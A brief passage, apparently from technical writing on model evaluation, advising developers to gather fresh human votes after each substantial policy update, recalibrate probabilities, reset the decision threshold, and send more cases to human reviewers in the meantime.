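For the same reason, developers should collect new votes on the new policy's responses after each substantial update, then use them to recalibrate the probabilities and choose the threshold again. Until they have enough votes, the system can send more cases to people.
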